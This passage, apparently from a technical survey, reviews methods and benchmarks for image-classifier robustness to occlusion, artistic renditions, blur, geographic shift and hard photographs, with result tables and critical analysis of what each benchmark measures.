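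DeiT's original training already included CutMix, so its "neither" version had probably seen such images before fine-tuning. That could hide a benefit in the transformers. It is less likely to explain the result for ResNeXt-50, which lost the most, because that model's usual training does not include CutMix.

### CompositionalNet

Unlike erasing methods, CompositionalNet, which Kortylewski, He and colleagues introduced, changes the network's design. It replaces the final layers of a convolutional network with a model of where an object's parts should be. The theory is that an ordinary classifier has no way to treat a region as something other than the object.

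1. VGG-16 turns the image into a feature map, which has a feature vector at each position.
2. Before training, a clustering procedure groups the feature vectors of all training images. The centre of each cluster tends to stand for a recurring pattern, such as a tyre, and so serves as a part detector.
3. For each class and position, the model stores how often each part occurs there. A side view of a car should have tyres at the lower left and lower right.
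4. Because parts move when an object turns, each class has four such templates, which come to represent different viewpoints.
5. Five occluder models store how often each part occurs in photographs that contain none of the target objects. They take no account of position, since an occluder can be anywhere.
6. At each position, the template competes with the best occluder model, and the one that fits the features better supplies the score.

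Leaving out a fixed allowance for how common occlusion is, the score of class *y* with template *m* is

*s*(*y*, *m*) = Σ max[*E*(*p*), *O*(*p*)],

where *E*(*p*) is the logarithm of the probability of the features at position *p* under the template, *O*(*p*) is the same under the best occluder model, and the sum runs over all positions. The highest score decides the class.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the maximum. In an image with four positions, a pedestrian hides the right half of a car. The car template scores −1 at each visible position and −9 at each hidden one, for a total of −20. The bus template fits the visible half less well, at −3 per position, but by chance fits the pedestrian's coat better, at −6 per position, for a total of −18. Without an occluder model, the classifier chooses "bus". If an occluder model scores −4 at each hidden position, the maximum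 selects that score for both classes, so the car totals −10 and the bus −14. The hidden positions now contribute the same amount to each class and no longer affect the decision.

An earlier version, from 2019, shows how much each component contributes. It ran VGG-16 first and passed the image to a part-based model only when VGG-16's confidence was below 60%. Kortylewski and colleagues also tested the part-based model by itself on the vehicles with pasted occluders. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last two columns are for vehicles that were 60–80% hidden.

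| Model | Clear | White boxes | Cut-out objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.6 | 50.2 | 42.7 |
| Parts, one template per class | 94.6 | 22.5 | 78.1 |
| The same with an occluder model | 89.4 | 70.0 | 84.2 |
| Four templates and an occluder model | 92.1 | 70.2 | 87.1 |

When the occluders are cut-out objects, matching parts to positions gives most of the improvement, even without an occluder model. With white boxes, part matching alone does worse than VGG-16, and the improvement comes from adding the occluder model. The occluder model also lowers the score on unoccluded vehicles by five points, presumably because it sometimes mistakes part of the vehicle for an occluder.

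The 2020 design largely removed that drawback by training the part detectors, templates and classifier together. The next table compares it with other networks on the real COCO vehicles. "Pasted" means that the training images included boxes and cut-out objects pasted over the vehicles. TDAPNet is a recurrent network discussed later.

| Network | Training images | Clear | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% | 60–80% |
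|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | clear | 99.1 | 88.7 | 78.8 | 63.0 |
| VGG-16 | pasted | 99.3 | 92.3 | 89.9 | 80.8 |
| TDAPNet | clear | 99.4 | 88.8 | 87.9 | 69.9 |
| TDAPNet | pasted | 98.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 | 79.5 |
| CompositionalNet | clear | 99.4 | 95.3 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| CompositionalNet | pasted | 99.4 | 95.8 | 91.8 | 90.4 |

CompositionalNet trained on clear vehicles did better than VGG-16 trained on occluded ones. In the last column, it leads VGG-16 trained on clear images by 23 points, or 17 of the 73 photographs.

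The part-based model's lead shrinks with a stronger base network. A longer paper with the same main title, *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020), builds the model on ResNeXt instead of VGG-16. When both networks were trained with pasted occluders, ordinary ResNeXt scored 89.0% on the most heavily hidden vehicles and the part-based version scored 91.8%, a difference of two photographs. When both were trained only on clear images, the scores were 73.9% and 91.8%. A part-based design therefore mainly makes up for a lack of training on occluded images, and adds little to a good network that has had such training.

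### Why CompositionalNet came last on IRUO

CompositionalNet was the least accurate of the 14 model versions that Kassaw and colleagues tested under real occlusion, although they had expected it to do well. It scored 32.1% on heavily occluded objects, compared with 43.0% for VGG-16. Occlusion doesn't explain most of this gap, since CompositionalNet was already nine points behind VGG-16 on unoccluded objects.

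They suggest that IRUO's classes and scenes are too varied for a model developed on vehicles. The longer CompositionalNet paper offers some support. It tested the model on 25, 50 and 100 ImageNet classes against a ResNeXt trained with Cutout. On clear images, the version with 1,024 part detectors trailed by 1.4, 2.3 and 2.9 points as the number of classes grew. It stayed ahead under occlusion, though accuracy was low. With 100 classes and 40–60% of the object hidden, it scored 32.6% and ResNeXt 25.5%. But IRUO has only 23 classes, so the number of classes cannot explain a nine-point deficit on clear objects.

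The kind of object is a more likely explanation. Most IRUO classes are animals, which bend, turn and lie down. Four templates with parts at fixed positions may be enough to represent a bus but not a cat. The longer *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* names animals as objects that the model should learn to represent better.

The type of occluder probably matters as well, because CompositionalNet's occluder models come from photographs without any target objects, whereas a real IRUO animal often stands behind another animal. An occluder that resembles a target object may fit an object template better than it fits the occluder models, and the network then treats it as evidence about the object. The published scores fit this explanation. CompositionalNet was somewhat more robust than VGG-16 to heavy occlusion by pasted cut-outs, losing 23.0 points relative to clear objects while VGG-16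 lost 27.5. But it lost more than VGG-16 under heavy real occlusion (34.6 points to 32.5) and when the pasted boxes had a zebra print (41.8 to 35.4). Zebra is one of IRUO's classes.

CompositionalNet also trailed VGG-16 on the smaller set that Kassaw and colleagues showed to people, from which they had removed blurred and tiny images. The gap was 7.6 points on unoccluded objects and 11.4 points under heavy occlusion, so poor picture quality does not seem to be the cause.

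### Correcting the feature vector

Other methods try to correct the network's features after an occluder has disturbed them. In *Boosting Occluded Image Classification via Subspace Decomposition Based Estimation of Deep Features* (Cen and Wang, 2020), covering 5% of an image changed about 95% of the entries in ResNet-152's final feature vector. The size of the change was nearly half the length of the original vector, so a method cannot simply ignore the affected entries.

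Cen and Wang found, however, that an occluder tends to shift the vectors of different objects in similar directions. They collected pairs of images, one clear and one with an occluder added, and recorded the difference between the two feature vectors. For a new image, they then express the feature vector *v* as

*v* = *Aα* + *Bβ* + *n*.

The columns of *A* are the feature vectors of clear training images, the columns of *B* are the recorded differences, and *n* is a remainder. The method solves for the coefficients *α* and *β*, keeps *Aα* as an estimate of the vector without the occluder, and discards the rest. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by about 22 points when 20% of the image was covered.

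In *Deep Feature Augmentation for Occluded Image Classification*, Cen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea during training. They compute the difference between the feature vectors of an occluded image and its clear version, add it to the feature vector of another clear image, and train the network to give that image its usual label. A difference computed from images of a flower can therefore simulate occlusion of a dog. In their main experiments, they add such a difference to nine out of ten training vectors. At test time, the network runs as usual.

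The test used ResNet-50 on 900 ImageNet classes, with cut-out objects covering 10% or 20% of the image. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For occluded images, the figure is an average over all occluders. In the second and third rows, both versions were also trained on a small number of occluded images.

| Test | Clear, ordinary training | Clear, with augmentation | Occluded, ordinary training | Occluded, with augmentation |
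|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known occluders, no occluded training images | 74.7 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 51.2 |
| Known occluders, some occluded training images | 74.4 | 74.7 | 46.0 | 55.1 |
| New occluders, some occluded training images | 74.5 | 74.6 | 43.0 | 46.9 |

Accuracy on clear images hardly changes, although it has plenty of room to rise, so this is the clearest case of a gain specific to occlusion. The gain depends heavily on training with the same occluders used in the test. It falls from 9.1 points to 3.9 with new occluders, even though these are other examples of the same kinds of object.

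The position of the occluder matters much less. In a smaller experiment with ResNet-18, Cen and colleagues recorded differences only for occluders in the centre of the image. Accuracy on images with the same occluders at random positions rose from 30.6% to 58.0%, as much as when the recorded set included those positions. VGG-16 did much worse with digits hidden on an unfamiliar side. This may be because, unlike ResNet-18, it does not average its final feature maps over positions, but the two tests also differ in other ways.

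The method suits tasks with a short list of possible occluders. On photographs of people wearing sunglasses, it raised a face recogniser's accuracy from 72.1% to 98.0%, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same images. On IRUO, it lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on clear objects and 1.7 points under heavy real occlusion when Kassaw and colleagues recorded differences for objects outside IRUO's classes, such as stop signs and refrigerators. They suspect the original gains depended on using the same occluders in training and testing.

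### Recurrent networks and completion

The experiments with masks and brain recordings suggest another explanation, which is that standard classifiers lack feedback. People seem to rely on signals from later to earlier stages of visual processing, but a standard classifier processes each image once, from the first layer to the last. Evidence of a car in a later layer therefore cannot reduce an earlier layer's response to the pedestrian.

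TDAPNet adds feedback of this kind. It uses its higher-level estimate of the object to suppress lower-layer features that do not belong to that object, then processes the image again. In the comparison by Kortylewski and colleagues, it scored 79.8% on vehicles 60–80% hidden by pasted objects, against 62.2% for VGG-16 and 88.4% for CompositionalNet. With real occluders at the same level of occlusion, it led VGG-16 by only seven percentage points, which amounted to five photographs, and the lead disappeared after both models were trained with pasted occluders. TDAPNet also compares images with stored prototypes of each class, so even its lead over VGG-16 on pasted objects may not be due to feedback alone.

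Feedback also gives a network more processing steps, as adding layers would. Gunasekaran and Jaiman found little benefit from adding layers. When trained on clear cars, their ResNet-101 beat their ResNet-50 by 0.4 points on clear cars and by 1.5 points with 33% of the image covered. If feedback helps people recognize occluded objects, the reason is probably what the returning signals do and not just the extra processing time.

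Completion methods use a generative network to fill in the hidden part of an object, then pass the repaired image to an ordinary classifier. Cen and colleagues note that many of these networks need to know the occluder's shape and position in advance, and that one trained to complete flowers will not complete birds. They also note that the filled region is often a blend of several plausible candidates, which can add evidence for the wrong class. For example, a realistic mouth generated for a covered face combines features of many people's mouths.

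Even a better generative network cannot add new information about the object in the picture, because it fills in the hidden part using only the visible part and what it learned in training. For the mug with the hidden handle, a completion network has no way to determine whether it should draw one. Completion can still help by removing misleading evidence and giving the classifier a more familiar picture. Combining several video frames, as Pflugfelder and colleagues did with objects behind foliage, can add information because each frame can reveal another piece of the object.

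### Masked-image pretraining

Masked-image pretraining hides a large share of an image's patches and trains a network to predict their pixels or features from the visible ones. This needs no labels, so the training set can be very large. Developers then usually discard the part of the network that makes the predictions and fine-tune the rest to classify images. They hope that a network able to predict a cat's hind legs from its head will also recognise the cat when a chair hides the legs.

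Li and colleagues found that pretraining a network on images with hidden patches helped in a test that removed squares from the image. Because the test resembled the pretraining, it measured resistance to a familiar kind of missing evidence. Such pretraining gives a network no obvious practice with misleading evidence, because the hidden patches are either absent or carry a standard marker, and the network never has to work out which pixels belong to the occluder.

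The 2026 results for DINOv2, whose training includes a form of masked prediction, fit that expectation. Its performance declined comparatively little in *PoseBench*, but vegetation and rubble still caused errors in the car experiment by Gijzen and colleagues. DINOv2's training set also differs from those of most competitors in size and variety, so its smaller decline on real objects may come from the data instead of the masking. Separating the two effects would require training two networks on the same images, only one of them with masked prediction, and testing both on photographs with real occluders.

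## Other shifts in the 2021 tests: artistic style, place, blur and hard photographs

AugMix, DeepAugment, pretraining and larger networks all failed to reduce the drop in performance from occlusion on DeepFashion Remixed. On other tests published around the same time, AugMix and DeepAugment together cut ResNet-50's errors on drawings and toys by about a sixth and its error score on artificially damaged photographs by nearly a third. Neither reduced the drop on shop fronts from a country absent from the training data. A network's score on one shift is therefore weak evidence about its score on another, such as occlusion.

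### Drawings, toys and other renditions

ImageNet's annotators were told to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings". For ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions), Hendrycks and colleagues reversed that rule and collected 30,000 pictures of objects from 200 ImageNet classes in the form of paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, sculptures, tattoos, toys and video-game graphics.

Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon". Online workers confirmed that each picture showed the right object, and graduate students then removed wrong labels and pictures that fitted several classes. The collection also includes line drawings from an earlier dataset. They chose classes partly by how easy renditions were to find, and strawberries are easier to find than radiators. They also wanted every error to be glaring, so they avoided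 asking annotators to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier.

The table compares error rates, in per cent, on ImageNet-R and on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. All rows except the last are for ResNet-50.

| Network | Renditions | Photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.9 | 7.9 | 56.0 |
| + adversarial training | 68.6 | 25.1 | 43.5 |
| + self-attention | 63.2 | 7.0 | 56.2 |
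| + pretraining on the full ImageNet | 62.8 | 7.0 | 55.8 |
| + speckle noise | 62.1 | 8.1 | 54.0 |
| + AugMix | 58.9 | 7.1 | 51.8 |
| + Style Transfer | 58.5 | 8.9 | 49.6 |
| + DeepAugment | 57.8 | 7.5 | 50.3 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.2 | 8.0 | 45.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 58.7 | 6.8 | 51.9 |

Adversarial training trains a network to withstand tiny pixel changes chosen to maximize its error. Its gap is the smallest in the table because it more than tripled the error on photographs, and its error on renditions is the highest. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix works better, lowering the error on renditions by 10.7 points and leaving the error on photographs almost unchanged.

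The paper gives no human score for ImageNet-R, but it cites earlier research in which people recognised scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs. Most of the 56-point gap is therefore probably avoidable. Part of the gap comes from changes other than the medium, since cartoonists exaggerate shapes, toymakers simplify them, and many drawings have no background.

### The texture-bias hypothesis

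One explanation for the gap is that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by texture, such as fur or scales, and use shape too little. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with pictures in which the two cues conflict, such as a photograph of a cat repainted with elephant skin using style transfer. ResNet-50 classified this picture as "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, "indri" (a lemur) with 26.4% and "black swan" with 9.6%, leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat. People shown such pictures relied mostly on shape.

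Geirhos and Michaelis showed that the bias toward texture is not built into the network's design. When they trained the same network on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet repainted in this way, it learned to rely on shape instead. A dog in Stylized-ImageNet may be painted in the style of any picture, so texture no longer predicts the label.

ImageNet-R is a good test of the hypothesis because a tattoo of a tiger keeps much of the tiger's shape but not the texture of its fur. Training with Style Transfer lowered the error on renditions by 5.4 points and raised the error on photographs by 1.0. The hypothesis predicts both changes, since texture is a useful cue in photographs.

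Bias towards texture explains only part of the loss, however. A network trained with Style Transfer still misclassified 58.5% of the renditions. Greater size alone gave ResNet-152 almost as large an improvement, with no change to the textures in its training images. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that larger networks may also be less biased towards texture, but they infer this from the lower error rather than measuring the bias.

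### How AugMix and DeepAugment alter images

AugMix randomly picks the alterations it blends. These include shifting the picture, reducing the number of colour levels (posterising) and inverting the brighter pixels (solarising). The blend looks odd but still shows the object.

DeepAugment's distortions are stranger, and it produces them in six steps:

1. Take a network that turns an image into a similar image. Hendrycks and colleagues used CAE, which compresses and reconstructs pictures, and EDSR, which increases their resolution.
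2. Damage its weights with a random selection of operations, such as setting weights to zero, reversing their signs or transposing the filters.
3. Pass a training photograph through the damaged network, and alter the intermediate values in some layers on the way, for example by reversing the sign of a random subset.
4. Save the output under the photograph's original label.
5. Before each new photograph, replace the damaged weights with a newly damaged set with a probability of 5%. One set therefore serves 20 photographs on average, while the alterations in step 3 change every time.
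6. Train the classifier on the original photographs together with the distorted copies from both networks.

The label usually stays correct because both networks learned to reproduce their input. Even when damaged, they tend to keep the picture's layout while changing its colours, edges and textures.

It turns out that the image network does not need any training. In a variant called Noise2Net, each of four blocks with random weights computes

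*x* + *ε* × *f*(*x*),

where *x* is the block's input, *f* is a set of random filters and *ε* is a random strength between 0.375 and 0.75. ResNet-50 trained on these images had an error of 57.6% on ImageNet-R, compared with 57.8% for the version with CAE and EDSR. The benefit therefore seems to come from the variety of the distortions and not from anything that CAE or EDSR learned about images. Using all three networks lowered the error to 56.0%.

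### Shop fronts from another country

None of this variety helped when the country changed. StreetView StoreFronts contains images of shop fronts that a detector cropped from Google's street-level photographs. Models must sort the businesses into 20 types, such as bakery, bank, dentist and gas station. The labels come from Google Maps listings, which a combination of models and human annotators matched to the images.

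Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on 200,000 pictures from the United States, Mexico and Canada, all taken in 2019 with a new camera system. One test set matches the training pictures in place, year and camera. Each of the other four differs in only one of these: the pictures were taken with an older camera, in 2018, in 2017, or in France.

ResNet-50's error was 27.2% without a shift, 28.6% with the old camera, 28.3% for 2018, 27.7% for 2017 and 56.7% in France. With roughly 10,000 pictures per set, each figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the effects of the camera and year are at the limit of what the test can detect.

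AugMix had the lowest French error, 55.4%, but it also had the lowest error without a shift, 26.6%. Style Transfer and DeepAugment raised the network's error on every set. For all five training methods, the French error was 28.6 to 29.5 points higher than the error without a shift, so the choice of method hardly affected the gap.

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the French errors to differences in architecture and shop design, and they found no comparable visual differences between years or cameras. Posterising or solarising a picture of an American pharmacy does not make it look like a French one, which would explain why augmentation does not help. The shift may also include the language of the shop signs, and if French streets have a different mix of businesses, that alone would change the average error.

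The researchers could keep each version of the dataset for only 30 days, so they compared only augmentation methods on it, not larger networks, self-attention or pretraining. They also give no human score, and an American who has never been to France might misjudge some of these shops too.

### Simulated blur and real blur

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, changes only the quality of the ImageNet validation photographs and keeps their objects, backgrounds and labels the same. It applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. The corruptions include noise, blur, simulated weather and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression.

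Some corruptions are harder than others, so the usual score compares each network with AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. For corruption *c*,

*CE*(*c*) = 100 × Σ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σ *E*′(*s*, *c*),

where *E* is the network's error rate, *E*′ is AlexNet's, and the sums run over the five strengths *s*. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions, and a lower value is better. ResNet-50's error under glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, averages 73%. AlexNet's is about 82%, so ResNet-50's score for this corruption is 89.

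ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7. AugMix lowers it to 65.3, DeepAugment to 60.4 and the two together to 53.6, although neither method uses any of the 15 corruptions in training. With both methods, error on clean photographs rises only slightly, from 23.9% to 24.2%.

Even within ImageNet-C, robustness to one corruption may not extend to another. Training ResNet-50 with speckle noise lowered its error score for shot noise, a similar kind of graininess, from 82 to 47, but lowered its error score for motion blur only from 78 to 77.

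Critics doubted that robustness to simulated corruptions helps with real ones. To test this for blur, Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 pictures from 100 classes, a set they called Real Blurry Images. The table compares error rates in per cent on these pictures with the average for ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur.

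| Network | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 58.7 |
| + adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |
| + speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 |
| + pretraining | 59 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 58 | 54.3 |
| + DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| + AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |

Across all ten networks, Spearman's rank correlation between the simulated and real blur results is about 0.94. Simulated blur therefore ranks the networks in nearly the same order as real blur, but it exaggerates the improvement from DeepAugment with AugMix, which is 20 points on simulated blur and 7 on real blur. Pasted boxes had a similar weakness as a substitute for real occluders.

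Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from evidence on blur alone that ImageNet-C's corruptions track real-world corruptions in general. That evidence doesn't show whether simulated snow and fog track real snow and fog as well. The 1,000 photographs also can't show how much real blur reduces accuracy, because there are no sharp versions of the same scenes.

### Photographs chosen because a network failed

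ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that a classifier got wrong. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) introduced it to find weaknesses that don't show up on easy, well-framed test pictures. It covers 200 classes, not all of them shared with ImageNet-R. ImageNet-A keeps the classes fixed and selects for pictures that are difficult for the classifier, whereas the other tests each change a single property of the pictures.

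The selection had four stages:

1. Download photographs with suitable user labels from iNaturalist (a site for wildlife observations), Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo.
2. Run two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. Delete the photograph if either version classifies any crop correctly or gives the correct class more than 15% confidence.
3. Limit each type of confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, to 15 photographs.
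4. Have graduate students who have memorised the classes pick out clear photographs that show only one of them.

The researchers started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. They kept the 8,925 that the networks got wrong, and the limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452. The students chose 80, about one in a thousand of the originals, and could have chosen hundreds more with more time. The finished dataset has 7,500 photographs.

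A newly trained ResNet-50 that was not used to select the photographs scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A, whereas ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would score about 90% on ImageNet-A. The next table gives accuracy in per cent for other networks and training methods.

| Network | ImageNet-A |
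|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2 |
| + adversarial training | 1.7 |
| + Style Transfer | 2.3 |
| + AugMix | 3.8 |
| + Cutout | 4.4 |
| + Mixup | 6.6 |
| + CutMix | 7.3 |
| + pretraining on the full ImageNet | 11.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1 |
| Res2Net-152, a revised ResNet | 22.4 |
| DeiT-small | 19.0 |
| DeiT-base | 28.2 |

Style Transfer, one of the better methods on ImageNet-R, does almost nothing for accuracy on the hard photographs. Cutout, which hides part of each training image, doubles accuracy, but only to 4.4%. Mixup does better without hiding anything. Changes to the network's design had larger effects. DeiT, a transformer, has a lead, but its training included Mixup and CutMix, so not all of that lead comes from its design.

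Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on 80% of the ImageNet-A photographs did not help either, and the network still scored below 2% on the rest. The errors evidently share no simple pattern that a network can learn from 6,000 examples.

The same paper introduced ImageNet-O, which tests whether a network can detect that an object belongs to none of the classes it was trained on. It contains 2,000 pictures of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes that ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence.

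### What the selection does to the scores

Building a test from one network's errors can distort its comparison with others. Suppose two networks each misclassify a tenth of a large collection, and their errors are unrelated. On a test made only of the first network's errors, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%, although they are equally accurate on the full collection.

DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 have different designs from ResNet-50, yet they scored only 2.2% and 2.6% on ImageNet-A. If their errors had been unrelated to ResNet-50's, they would have scored close to their usual accuracy on these classes. The low scores therefore reflect weaknesses that a whole generation of convolutional networks had in common.

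It is much less reliable for ranking those networks. VGG-16 is older than ResNet-50 and less accurate on ordinary photographs, but scores slightly higher here. AlexNet, which is older still, scores 1.8%, ahead of ResNet-18 with 1.2%. When scores are this low, being different from ResNet-50 may raise a network's score more than being a better network does.

For the same reason, the test may favour transformers. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) trained many designs with the same settings. The transformer Swin-B came first on ImageNet-A, fifth on ordinary ImageNet photographs and outside the top five on ImageNet-C. ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network, came second on ImageNet-A and first on the other two tests. These rankings don't show whether Swin is better at hard photographs or simply makes errors that resemble ResNet-50's less.

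The selection also affects the comparison with people, because it left out photographs that the networks could classify and those that the students judged unclear to a person. The 88-point gap between ResNet-50 and people therefore shows that some photographs are clear to people but hard for the network. It does not show how often a user would come across one.

### Backgrounds, small objects and wrong labels

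Hendrycks and colleagues inspected tens of thousands of candidate photographs and describe several kinds of error. Networks confused hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and labelled scenes with snow "shovel". They also relied too much on colour and texture. Their labels for successive frames of a swimming alligator included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, measured how much the background contributes to errors on ImageNet-A. They found that its objects tend to be smaller than those in ImageNet and to appear against more cluttered or unusual backgrounds, such as a beach behind a stingray. They also made heat maps of the regions that influenced a ResNeXt-50 network's predictions on 100 of the photographs. In about 70% of the errors, the highlighted region did not overlap the object.

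Ten volunteers then cropped the photographs to the object. They discarded 127 because the picture contained objects from several classes or they could not find the labelled object. One photograph labelled "lynx" also showed chairs, which are another ImageNet class, and one labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance. The discarded photographs make up only 1.7% of the dataset, so multiple objects and wrong labels explain few of the errors.

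Cropping the pictures raised accuracy from 0% to 25.2% for the ResNet-50 used to select them, from 5.9% to 34.8% for ResNeXt-101, and from 38.1% to 49.3% for EfficientNet-B7, a stronger convolutional network. ResNet-50's improvement is partly an artefact of the selection, because it had failed on every original picture and its score could not fall. ResNeXt-101 was not used in the selection and gained even more, so the background does affect accuracy.

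Cropping also makes the object larger when the network resizes the picture to its usual input size. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues gave ResNet-50 the cropped objects at roughly their original size. It scored 16.9%, which suggests that removing the background accounts for about two thirds of the improvement from cropping and enlargement for the rest.

Networks still scored well below people when the background was removed. Li and colleagues built a subset of 3,286 photographs in which the object fills about as much of the frame as it does in ImageNet, again excluding those that ResNet-50 could classify once cropped. The best network they compared scored 49.6%, while two people tested on 600 of these photographs scored 79.5% and 76.7%. The human scores come from practised viewers. The researchers had trained four people on the classes and kept the two who scored at least 90%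 on normal photographs.

The remaining difficulty comes from the objects' pose, lighting or occlusion. ImageNet-A has no labels for any of these, so its scores cannot show how much of the lost accuracy is due to occlusion.

### Which remedies helped on which tests

*The Many Faces of Robustness* summarizes its results in a table that it calls highly simplified. A plus means the evidence favours the remedy, and a minus means there is no such evidence or the evidence is against it.

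| Remedy | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed | StreetView StoreFronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | + | + | + | + | − | not tested |
| Self-attention | + | + | + | − | − | not tested |
| Diverse data augmentation | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| Pretraining | + | + | + | − | − | not tested |

No remedy has a plus in every column. "Self-attention" here means small modules that reweight the feature maps of a convolutional network, so the minus signs in that row don't apply to vision transformers. The paper uses the differences between columns to argue, against Taori and colleagues, that augmentation can help with natural shifts as well as synthetic ones.

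The minus for pretraining in the ImageNet-R results refers only to pretraining on the full ImageNet collection. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures, with their hashtags as labels. The next table compares it with the same network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. The first two columns are error rates in per cent, the third is mCE and the last is accuracy in per cent.

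| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet error | ImageNet-R error | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.7 | 57.5 | 66.7 | 10.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1 | 47.9 | 44.5 | 11.5 |
| Instagram pretraining | 17.8 | 24.2 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

Augmentation was better against corruptions, and Instagram pretraining was far better on renditions and hard photographs. The abstract states that the new method outperforms models pretrained on 1,000 times more labelled data, but this is true only on ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded the Instagram result from their conclusion about ImageNet-R because Instagram contains many drawings and other renditions, so the test may not have been a distribution shift for that network.

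### What leading models score now

The scores from 2021 are now mainly of historical interest. *DINOv3* (2025) compares recent image encoders, networks that turn a picture into features other programs can use, by keeping each encoder fixed and training only a final classification layer on ImageNet. PEcore, from *Perception Encoder* (2025), and SigLIP 2 learned from images with text, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. The ImageNet-C column shows an error score, so lower is better. The other columns show accuracy in per cent.

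| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3 | 92.2 | 89.0 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 92.2 | 84.6 | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 91.1 | 86.9 | 19.6 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 81.7 | 24.1 |

In 2021, ResNet-50's accuracy was 36.1% on ImageNet-R and 2.2% on ImageNet-A. PEcore scores 89.0% on ImageNet-A, about the accuracy originally estimated for graduate students. Encoders like PEcore are far larger than ResNet-50 and have trained on far more data, possibly including pictures like those in the tests. They also receive larger input images, which helps with small objects. Li and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy on cropped ImageNet-A photographs from 16.9% to 27.0% by doubling the input size.

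Other recent results are similar or higher. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) lists 95.5% on ImageNet-R for Model Soups ViT-G, a specialised vision transformer. In *MoE-ViE*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report that their largest encoder scores 0.6 points higher than PEcore on ImageNet-A when both match pictures to class names without training on ImageNet labels.

ImageNet-C has also become much easier for recent models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that these models' scores had levelled off. They designed more artificial distortions to replace ImageNet-C, partly because web collections already contain blurred and compressed pictures. Corruptions still reduce accuracy somewhat, and in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), glass blur lowered a large CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy by 9.4%.

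The comparison in *DINOv3* includes neither StreetView StoreFronts nor Real Blurry Images, so the progress on drawings and hard photographs is not direct evidence of progress on photographs of foreign streets.

Even among current encoders, doing well on one shift doesn't guarantee doing well on another. SigLIP 2 is 11 points better than DINOv2 on renditions but has a worse error score on corruptions. Zhang and colleagues' results for smaller encoders show a similar split. SigLIP 2 and their own model are nearly level on ordinary photographs, scoring 78.2% and 79.3% on ImageNet, but SigLIP 2 leads on ImageNet-R (91.7% against 89.9%) and trails on ImageNet-A (55.0% against 68.0%).

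## Whether higher accuracy on standard tests brings robustness

On most of the distribution shifts tested so far, accuracy under the shift rises with standard accuracy, but the gap between the two shrinks slowly or not at all, and few models do better under the shift than their standard accuracy predicts. Each of these three results needs separate evidence. Between ResNet-50 and PEcore, accuracy rose by 13 points on ImageNet and by 56 points on ImageNet-R, but these gains alone don't show that classifiers become robust simply by getting better at the standard test.

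### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues devised a measure of how far a model beats the prediction. For a model *f*, let acc₁(*f*) be its standard accuracy and acc₂(*f*) its shifted accuracy. The baseline *β*(*x*) is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is *x*. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the expected value:

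*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*)).

To find the baseline, they take models trained on the usual ImageNet training set without any robustness method, plot shifted against standard accuracy, and fit a straight line. Before fitting, they convert every accuracy *a* to its logit, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The baseline is therefore

ln(*β*/(1 − *β*)) = *m* × ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) + *c*,

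where *m* and *c* are the slope and intercept of the line. The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, so it counts for much more than a rise from 60% to 61%. A line fitted to plain percentages can also predict impossible values, such as a negative accuracy for a very weak model.

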